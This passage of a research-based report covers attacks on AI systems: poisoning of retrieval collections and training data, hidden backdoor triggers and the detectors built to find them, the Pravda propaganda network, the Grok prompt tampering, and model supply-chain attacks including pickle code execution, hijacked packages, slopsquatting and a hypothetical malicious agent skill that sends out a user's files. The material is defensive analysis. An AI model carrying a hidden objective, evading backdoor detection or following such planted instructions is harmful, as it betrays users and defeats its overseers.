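*Vis-Poison* (2026) gives figures for each step of an attack that used altered images in collections of 30,000 items. One system design searched written captions of the images, and the other compared images and questions directly. In the caption-based design, the poisoned images reached the model in 57.2% to 79.8% of cases on one collection and 67.0% to 88.0% on another. Across six models and both designs, the whole attack succeeded roughly 40% to 65% of the time. The gap suggests that the attack often failed even when the poisoned images reached the model.

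Getting the search to return a poisoned document is not enough for text either. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) tested an older method that poisons only the document collection. On two of the collections, this method usually produced the attacker's chosen answer less than 1% of the time. The paper's own attack, which also injects text into the user's question, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on seven models with an easier collection. But altering a user's question requires much more access than adding a document.

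Unlike poisoned training data, poisoned documents tend to become less effective as the collection grows. *Vis-Poison* found this with images, and a reproduction of PoisonedRAG found it when the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. The system retrieves only a few passages for each question, and a larger collection is more likely to contain good passages on the same subject that displace the poisoned ones. The attacker's best targets are therefore questions that the company's documents barely cover.

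A company can also compare the retrieved passages and discard groups that are suspiciously similar. Chen and colleagues designed their attack to evade this check. The attack writes each false passage in a different style with different supporting details, and uses one passage to cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. It matched or beat earlier attacks in most of their tests, with the largest gains against defences that look for clusters or contradictions.

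Their attacker knew the exact question and the correct answer in advance. A real attacker would have to guess how employees or customers phrase their questions. That is easy for questions about a refund policy and much harder for a question that only a few people inside the company would ask.

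## Has a deployed model been secretly manipulated, and could anyone tell?

None of the best-known cases shows that an attacker secretly changed the weights of a model in commercial use. This is only weak reassurance, because nobody has a reliable way to find a well-hidden backdoor without knowing its trigger.

| Case | Did the weights change? | Who was responsible | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
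| Pravda network, since 2022 | Unknown | A network of pro-Kremlin websites | Some chatbots repeated its false claims or cited its pages |
| Grok, May 2025 | No, by the developer's account | Apparently an employee, whom the company did not name | Users received false claims they had not asked about |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Yes | A security company, as a demonstration | The company published its method as a warning |

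PoisonGPT was an open model that the company Mithril Security edited to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name similar to the original developer's. This showed that an altered model can pass for a genuine one, but the company itself revealed the edit.

Suspected backdoors are harder to classify because a model that behaves oddly in particular circumstances may have learned to do so by accident from its training data. Outsiders rarely have a clean copy of the model to compare it with.

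### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems to read, a tactic called "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the people who coined that term, describes this only as the network's "potential intent".

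In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the Pravda network's false stories and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate, with 21 of 416 answers from four chatbots (5%) supporting a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and only four of those did so to support a false claim.

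The later study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The study's own evidence is also limited, because its 416 answers came from repeating 13 questions on a single day in April 2025.

The study attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 came in response to narrow questions, and the study argues that successful grooming would have shown up across many subjects. This is doubtful because a propagandist who floods the web would probably succeed first on subjects that few others have covered. The study gives stronger evidence that the effect was small than that it was unintended.

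Neither test shows that the network changed any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a provider can block a site that supplies bad results. To find out what a model has learned, researchers have to test it without search.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, describes such a test. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article to see whether it could write the rest. The article, published by the Russian broadcaster RT in January 2023, made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced it almost word for word. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

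The researchers could not test for Pravda articles in the same way, because most appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. They found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab's evidence supports the claim that propaganda has entered the training data of at least one model, which is narrower than its conclusion that LLM training data "has already been compromised". A model that can complete an RT article might still answer a question about the laboratories correctly. A model also doesn't necessarily learn every text that has been archived. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of that material.

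The 40,000 Pravda articles can't be compared directly with the 250 documents that implanted a backdoor in the experiment described earlier. Those documents all linked the same trigger to the same response, while the articles cover many subjects.

Developers can also remove known propaganda before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with the Pravda network's domains. Filtering by domain can still miss claims that other sites have repeated. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network's sites.

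### The changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

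xAI said the change had bypassed its code review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). CNN's headline, *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*, goes further than the company's quoted words, but the article reports that xAI did not identify anyone.

If xAI's account is right, the weights never changed, and the company could fix the problem by restoring the old instructions. The incident therefore was not model manipulation as defined here, but it still shows that one person inside a company can alter a system the public is using.

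Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because xAI did not disclose exactly how the system had changed, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. The company has since published Grok's system prompts, but users can't verify that Grok is running on them.

Users noticed the change quickly because Grok kept raising the subject unprompted. If the new instructions had affected only questions about one company's products, users might have taken much longer to notice.

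### Could an outsider get poison into the training data?

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant text in training data by buying expired domains that a dataset still lists or by editing Wikipedia. But they did not test whether the planted text would get past the filters that developers apply before training. Wikipedia also makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset.

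Graf and colleagues tested the attack through public comment sections mentioned earlier. They replaced real comments on archived pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The table shows how much got past each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
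| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language check | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| The page survives removal of duplicates | No measurable effect |

Multiplying these shares gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.13%

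To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which automated software could easily do.

The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live sites, so they did not test whether moderators or spam filters would remove the comments. Their comments also averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, while the documents in the earlier experiment contained about 420,000 tokens. There is therefore no reason to assume that 250 comments would be enough.

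Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, the behaviour that 250 documents had been enough to cause. But about two-thirds of the poison that made false claims in ordinary language survived.

Later training can also weaken an attacker's manipulation. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons, so the remaining difference could be chance.

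A backdoor also requires somebody to use its trigger once the model is in service. Biased claims need no trigger, so anyone who asks which vaccine is better could receive the attacker's answer.

Developers could make it harder to manipulate a model through comments by stripping them from pages before training. They could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with suspicion.

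### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually evaluate a model by giving it a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. Those questions are unlikely to contain a trigger the developers don't know about.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents with a backdoor that leaks data through their tools when triggered by a combination of particular words. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, but the models' scores on MT-Bench, a common test of conversation, fell by less than 1%. With triggers of two or three words, at most about 0.3% of ordinary requests set off the backdoor by accident. Even at that rate, MT-Bench's 80 questions would set it off in only about one run in five. The tester would then have to recognise the leak, which could look like normal tool use.

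Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 30 years. A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, which no list of words would cover.

### What the new detectors can find

The most successful detectors need access to the model's weights or internal activity. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. On versions of three small models (GPT-2, Qwen and SmolLM2), the method flagged every backdoor. It also flagged two of six clean models, apparently because their developers had trained them at a lower learning rate. A correction removed these false alarms without missing any backdoors. On Qwen, however, the alarm threshold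 is based on a single clean model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes another model to match a suspect model's internal activity, then looks for subjects on which the suspect's activity still seems unusual. The trigger's subject stood out in all eight backdoored models tested, four of which came from other developers. One model's trigger was a message expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary mentions of Harry Potter and obsessions with other fictional series stood out too, though neither met the trigger condition. A tester may therefore not need to guess the exact trigger, but the list of subjects must include something similar to it.

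Customers of a hosted model usually can't examine its weights, so they have to check for backdoors by prompting it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it to see whether it eventually produces its own trigger. Across six models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, but it found none on one of the models. On clean models, it raised two false alarms in 1,185 iterations, or 0.17%. At that rate, a clean model would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm over 142 iterations, the number run on the backdoored Qwen-3.

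Other detectors monitor a model while it runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how often a detector gives a triggered input a higher suspicion score than an ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5. All the methods scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well. When the trigger depended on a user's biography, two standard methods did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. *BackFlush* (2026) likewise criticises earlier detectors for assuming that triggers are narrow and explicit.

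*SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors using a technique that many providers already have for speeding up large models. A small "draft" model guesses the next tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. A clean draft model can't predict what a backdoor will produce, so an unusual number of rejections is a warning sign. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of requests that triggered the backdoor looked normal. The method can fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, and short answers cause many of its false alarms.

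A monitor like this can't show in advance that a model hasn't been manipulated, because it has nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger. It could still protect a company by stopping the response at that moment.

These results are promising, but most of the tests used backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves, often in small models. They don't show how well the detectors would work on a large commercial model altered by someone trying to evade detection.

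### The dispute over tampering

Bengio and colleagues define tampering as interfering with an AI system's development to change how it behaves once deployed. Tampering can insert a backdoor or a "hidden objective", which covertly guides a model's behaviour. They say its feasibility in practice "has not been established", although researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives.

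Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about what will happen as models improve. Some expect that more capable models could carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour, and that attackers will be able to insert objectives that are hard to detect. One fear is that a small group could gain covert influence over very powerful systems. Others expect security measures to be enough. Bengio and colleagues cite only one work for this second view, Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (2025), which they also cite for the first. Their account therefore shows that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view.

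The difficulty of secretly manipulating a model depends largely on the attacker's access. An outsider's text has to be collected, pass filtering and keep its effect through later training, and the outsider can't see any of these stages. An employee with access to the training system could avoid most of these obstacles by adding examples near the end of training. Safeguards against employees include limiting who can change the data or weights, recording every change and requiring a second person to approve it.

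The Grok incident shows that such controls can fail at a major developer. It is weaker evidence that an employee could plant a hidden objective, because editing a prompt takes far less skill than retraining a model to behave normally until a chosen moment.

### Why few known cases prove little

Suppose ten deployed models had backdoors, and each backdoor had a 5% chance of discovery within a year. The chance that nobody would discover any of them is:

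0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If each backdoor had only a small chance of being discovered in a year, a year without a discovery would do little to distinguish a world with ten backdoored models from a world with none. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of finding none of the ten would be only 0.1%, so a year without a discovery would be strong evidence against there being ten. These figures are invented, but the true chance of discovery is probably low, because today's detectors are limited and few people outside AI companies can examine commercial models.

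The lack of known cases is very weak evidence against backdoors that nobody has used yet. It is stronger evidence against backdoors that attackers use often, because each use gives a victim or an investigator another chance to notice.

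## How can an AI supply chain be compromised?

An attacker can compromise an AI supply chain by altering something an organisation downloads, or by getting it to download the wrong thing. Most of these attacks run malicious code on the organisation's computers, and ordinary software security can stop many of them. However, checking a file's format, version or signature can't show that a model's weights are free of a backdoor.

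### One application's dependencies

Suppose the company runs its assistant on a downloaded copy of an open model that someone else has fine-tuned for customer email. Its developers use an open-source library to load the model and rent cloud machines to run it. A gateway sends simple requests to this model and harder ones to a commercial model. The table lists what the company takes on trust at each link in this supply chain.

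| Link | What the company trusts |
|---|---|
| Base model | That the developer trained it as described and nobody has altered the weights since |
| Fine-tuned copy | That it comes from the stated base model, with no undisclosed changes |
| Dataset | That nobody poisoned the fine-tuning examples |
| Loading library | That it opens model files safely and the installed package matches the public source code |
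| Model gateway | That it doesn't leak the messages and keys it handles |
| Agent tools | That each tool does only what its description says |
| Hosting account | That the cloud service runs the file the company uploaded |

Each link in the chain has its own suppliers. Plexal and GCSCC describe "grey zones" in the chain, where it is unclear who has control or responsibility. One is the automated system that builds a company's software. It often downloads packages and updates from public registries on its own, so the company's dependencies can change without anyone there deciding to change them.

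### How a model file can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object as well as its data. This rebuilding is called deserialization, and Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain how an attacker can exploit it:

1. When a library saves a model, parts of the model can specify a function that will rebuild them, such as one that reads weights from a file.
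2. Pickle writes the function's name and inputs into the file.
3. When somebody loads the file, Python finds the named function and runs it with those inputs.
4. An attacker can create a file that names a different function, such as one that sends a command to the operating system.

A malicious command in a model file runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file, before the model has received any questions. Testing the model's answers doesn't protect against this, because the tester has to load the file first.

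A restricted loader blocks any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, introduced one in 2022 and now uses it by default. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular model repositories that offered only pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model needed a function that the loader would block. Some libraries turn the restriction off to load such models, which leaves their users unprotected.

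PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a library's source code to identify which functions its models need, and allows only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still do harm by combining allowed functions.

### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file stores weights and contains no instructions for rebuilding objects, so loading it doesn't run any code hidden in the file.

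The safetensors format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights. The edit described earlier, which changed 6,144 numbers in a model, would work just as well in a safetensors file. Converting a manipulated model from pickle to safetensors removes any hidden code but keeps the backdoor.

In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files. Many of these also offered safetensors, a safer format, so a company has to make sure its software loads the safetensors file instead.

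Fine-tuned copies often keep the original model's format. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found 24 models that others had fine-tuned from a text classifier whose pickle file a scanner had flagged as dangerous. Only four had switched to safetensors. The company can convert a model that is available only as a pickle file, but this is safest on an isolated machine because conversion usually involves loading the file.

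### Code and settings beside the weights

A model repository can contain code as well as weights, often because the model has a design that standard libraries don't support. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, this code runs only if the developer turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Turning it on lets the repository's owner run code on the developer's machine, even if the weights are in safetensors. Nguyen, Le and Babar found developers using this option in the same command that loaded a flagged model. They also cite research on malicious configuration files, which can make the loading software run code without any change to the model file.

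One study extracted recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no sign in them that developers verified where a model came from. This is better evidence of careless habits than of attacks, because a scanner can flag a harmless model. The most common flagged model in the study's wider data was one that Hugging Face uses for testing.

The simplest protection is to leave the option off and choose a model that the library supports directly. If the company needs the extra code, a developer should review it, pin the exact version so that the owner's later changes aren't loaded, and run the model in isolation.

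### Lookalike and reclaimed names

Developers usually download a model by specifying its publisher and name. An attacker can register a similar name and hope that somebody mistakes it for the original, as Mithril Security demonstrated with PoisonGPT. The same trick works with software packages. Plexal and GCSCC describe a 2022 attack in which a malicious package called "torchtriton" imitated a component of PyTorch and stole data from users' machines.

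Software can also download a malicious model when it requests the correct name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model under it. Software that still requested the original model would then download the new one.

The danger is harder to notice if the publisher first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to update their code. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops working and users receive the attacker's model. If the publisher deletes the account without transferring the model, requests fail until somebody takes the name, which gives users some warning.

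Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both still offered models from deleted accounts. For each service, they registered the name of one of these accounts and uploaded a model containing hidden code under it. When the service deployed the model, the code gave them access to the machine running it. After they reported the problem, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers no longer exist.

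A company can protect itself by requesting an exact revision of a model as well as its name. The revision's identifier depends on its contents, so an attacker who has taken over the name can't supply a different model under the same identifier. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and keeping a copy in trusted storage. They also suggest searching the company's code, including default settings and comments, for model names that an attacker could take over.

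### Hijacked package accounts

Attackers can also publish malicious packages under a supplier's real name if they gain access to its account. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway discussed earlier, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they used an exposed token, a credential for publishing packages. The token was exposed through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

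Reviewing LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, points out that the code on GitHub was clean and only the published packages were malicious.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect its official container image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs to run, because the image specifies exact versions of its dependencies. Developers who installed the latest version of LiteLLM while the malicious one was available could have received it.

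A company can also record a package's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. But as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes, the malicious LiteLLM packages had valid hashes because they were real uploads to PyPI. A hash shows that a file is the same one the company chose earlier, which doesn't help if that file was already malicious.

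The handbook suggests waiting seven days before using a new release, to give others time to discover malware. The company would need an exception for urgent security fixes, since waiting would leave known flaws unpatched.

Suppliers can use "trusted publishing", where the registry accepts packages only from a specified build process and the supplier has no long-lived token that an attacker could steal. An attacker who controls the build process could still publish through it, and the compromised scanner was running in LiteLLM's build process. The Mozilla.ai guide's claim that trusted publishing eliminates the method of attack therefore seems too strong.

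In July 2026, the PyPI registry began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement by Seth Larson that Willison quotes. Previously, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old release, and a company that had specified the version number but not the hash might have installed it.

### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. But in an attack known as "slopsquatting", an attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the nonexistent package names in their output, and register malicious packages under those names. A developer who follows a model's recommendation to install one of these packages then installs the attacker's code.

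In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each in April 2026, then checked the package names they recommended against the live PyPI and npm registries in November (npm is the main registry for JavaScript). Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist when the models recommended them.

| Model | Invented names as a share of package mentions | Responses with at least one invented name |
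|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of requests. A 2024 study that used the same requests found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, counted by package mentions. DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model in the newer test, so its result doesn't show that all open models have improved. The newer test also didn't cover agents that can look up a package before recommending it, and these agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

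All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several models. The registries prevent outsiders from registering some of these names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them.

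Checking that a package exists is not enough, because the attacker's package exists too. A company can limit installations to an approved list and have someone check the publisher and history of any new package. If a coding agent can install packages without approval, it should run in an isolated environment.

### Agent tools and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links models to outside software and data through programs called MCP servers, which provide tools. When the model chooses a tool, the server carries out the action and returns the result to the model's context.

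A malicious server can put a prompt injection in a tool's description or results, but it can also steal data without misleading the model. For example, a server that sends email for a company's assistant could secretly copy each message to an attacker. The assistant would be using the tool correctly, and nothing in its context would reveal the theft.

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A malicious skill for preparing expense reports could include an instruction to upload the user's financial files to an outside address for "validation". A scanner that looks for malicious code might miss this instruction because it is written in ordinary language. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text may not help either, since the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

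A legitimate tool can also install a compromised package as a dependency. LiteLLM warned that MCP servers and agent frameworks could have automatically installed malicious versions of its package if they depended on LiteLLM without pinning its version.

The company should review a tool's code and a skill's instructions before installing them, pin the version, and review any changes. If someone else runs the MCP server, the company can't control when the server's code changes, but it can still limit the server's permissions and require new approval when a tool's description changes.

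### The hosting account

A company can choose a safe model and still end up running a different one. In *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison*, VPNCentral describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. The software used a cloud storage area with a predictable name and checked whether it existed, but not whether it belonged to the customer.

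An attacker who knew the customer's project ID could create the storage area first, wait for the customer to upload a model, and replace it before Vertex AI loaded it. Security researchers at Unit 42 called this attack "Pickle in the Middle". Google has fixed the flaw.

Checking the model's hash at download would not have prevented this attack, because the attacker replaced the file later. The company would have to check the hash again just before the service loads the model. It should also confirm that it owns the storage area.

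### A valid signature on a backdoored model

A digital signature lets a company check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature belongs to that exact file.

Suppose a reputable publisher fine-tunes a model to review invoices, using examples from a contractor. The contractor has included poisoned examples that teach the model to approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. The publisher's tests don't include the phrase, so they don't detect this behavior. The publisher saves the model as safetensors, signs the file and uploads it.

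Suppose a company downloads a model and checks its signature with the publisher's public key. The signature is valid, which shows that the file came from the publisher and nobody has altered it since it was signed. But the model already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it, so the company's copy has the backdoor too.

The table compares this case with some others.

| What happened | Is the publisher's signature valid? | Is the model safe? |
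|---|---|---|
| A contractor poisoned the training data before the publisher signed the model | Yes | No |
| An attacker stole the private key and signed a manipulated model | Yes | No |
| An attacker manipulated the model after the publisher signed it | No | No |
| The publisher made a harmless correction to the file and forgot to sign it again | No | Yes |

The company also has to get the right public key. If an attacker can replace both the file and the key, the company may accept a false signature. LiteLLM now signs its container images and recommends getting the key from a fixed point in its source-code history. An attacker can't alter that point without changing its identifier.

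Unlike a signature, a provenance record states how the publisher made a file, such as which code, data and base model went into it. For a software package, someone can compare the published file with its source code. LiteLLM did this for its earlier releases after the attack, and a similar comparison would have exposed the malicious versions.

Checking a model's provenance record is much harder. Nobody can confirm which data produced the weights by reading them. Repeating the training would be expensive and might not produce exactly the same weights, even if the record were accurate.

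### Inventories and isolation

A component inventory lists the models, datasets, packages and services that a system uses, ideally with their exact versions. Plexal and GCSCC recommend an "AIBOM", or AI bill of materials, as a safeguard against backdoors and poisoned models. An inventory can't detect either problem, but once someone discovers a compromised component, it helps a company find the systems that use it.

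After the LiteLLM attack, a company with a complete inventory could have looked up the two malicious versions, including any copies that other software had installed. Without an inventory, it would have had to search its machines and build records. But an inventory depends on what suppliers disclose. A fine-tuned model's page on Hugging Face can name its base model, but that information comes from the fine-tuned model's publisher.

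Isolation limits the damage if these checks fail. A company can load models, install packages and run tools in an environment that has no unnecessary passwords or keys and only limited internet access. When Saraf and Balassiano tested hidden code on Vertex AI, it reached only a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud environment. On Azure, the code gained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them a starting point inside the customer's cloud environment.

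Isolation can't protect the company from the invoice model's backdoor, because the model can approve a fraudulent invoice without leaving its container. The company will lose money if it then pays that invoice.

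## How common are malicious models, packages and tools?

Malicious models are rare on public registries. A scan in spring 2026 found about one malicious model in every 2,560 new uploads to Hugging Face, and most of those look like demonstrations by people testing scanners. Malicious software packages have done more demonstrable harm, because an attacker with one stolen credential can put malware into a program that many organisations already use.

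### Flagged models and malicious ones

A scanner flags a model when its file contains something that could do harm, such as a call to a function that can run other programs. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. Pickle files use function calls to rebuild a saved model, so harmless files often contain calls that look suspicious.

Kellas and colleagues describe a model that picks out names in English text and has more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner warns users about parts of the model's file. The researchers checked the file's operations against the source code of the library that produced it and concluded that the model was harmless, but few companies would do this for every model they use.

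A database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged 16,977 Hugging Face models by January 2026, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who studied how developers load flagged models. The database covered about 1.4 million repositories in April 2025, so roughly one in 80 was flagged, or fewer if its coverage has grown since. The flagged models include YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model from Ultralytics.

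The researchers then looked for these models in public code, packages and applications.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Code repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Base models for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

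Use is concentrated in a few models. One text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, appears in 449 of the GitHub repositories and 82 of the hosted applications.

Much of this code would offer little protection if a flagged model were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for security, and found that 553 lacked a safeguard against the flaw the scanner had reported. Sometimes the developer had left an available safeguard off, and sometimes the loading function didn't offer one.

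The 22.1% figure therefore measures possible exposure, not the share of malicious models that developers actually use. Nguyen and colleagues note that the labels come from automated scanners and that a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran that part of the program. They also say that their results do not show any confirmed exploitation.

### What happened when researchers ran the models

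A stricter test is to run each model and record what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a program that loads a model in an isolated process, gives it a suitable input and records its requests to the operating system. ModelShield reports a model as malicious only if it detects a harmful action, such as opening a command line or reading a private key and sending it to another machine.

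They used it on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, and none among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, it would have found about 16 on the other two registries combined, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ali and Case note that both attackers and security researchers target Hugging Face more than other platforms.

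The names of the 41 models suggest that researchers uploaded most of them. Thirty-one contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). Four accounts uploaded 22 of the models. Thirty-five of the 41 had no downloads when ModelShield found them, and the most downloaded, with 192, was named as a proof of concept for bypassing a scanner.

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes, while the real weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. Loading it gave an attacker remote control of a command line on the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield found it, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers. It had no downloads, and it was still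 online in September, although Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged it.

The researchers kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. Again, they classed two as real-world malware. One had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Automated programs probably made many of these downloads, because so many people are unlikely to have found an unknown model that quickly.

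The table shows how much the rate depends on what is counted.

| What is counted | Number | Models examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in Protect AI's database | 16,977 | About 1.4 million | 1 in 80 |
| Harmful when run, spring 2026 | 41 | 105,000 | 1 in 2,560 |
| The same, without "bypass" or "poc" in the name | 10 | 105,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Real-world malware, spring 2026 | 2 | 105,000 | 1 in 52,500 |
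| Harmful when run, later scan | 105 | 224,164 | 1 in 2,130 |
| Real-world malware, later scan | 2 | 224,164 | 1 in 112,000 |

A company that chose 20 of the spring uploads at random would have had about a 0.8% chance of picking at least one of the 41, but companies mostly use well-known models. The 41 models had 424 downloads in total when ModelShield found them. Kellas and colleagues report that repositories containing pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, about five million times as many.

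That comparison is reassuring about untargeted malware, but less so about an attacker pursuing a particular company, who needs only the right person to download the malware once.

### Why an earlier scan found a lower rate

MalHug, a detection system that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 7,750. ModelShield's rate was three times as high, but that doesn't show the danger tripled.

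MalHug analysed suspicious code in model files and dataset-loading scripts, while ModelShield ran the models, so each would miss some malicious code that the other would catch.

They also examined different collections. ModelShield scanned recent uploads, some of them only hours old. MalHug's much larger collection probably included many older models, and the worst of those may already have been unavailable. Of the 41 that ModelShield found, 12 were no longer available by September 2026. Scanning the same uploads then would have given a rate of about one in 3,600.

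Finally, a few testers who upload many models can change the rate. One account uploaded nine of the 41 models, and without it the rate would have been about one in 3,280. There may also have been a real increase, since Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year. But more uploads by researchers would look the same in these counts as more attacks.

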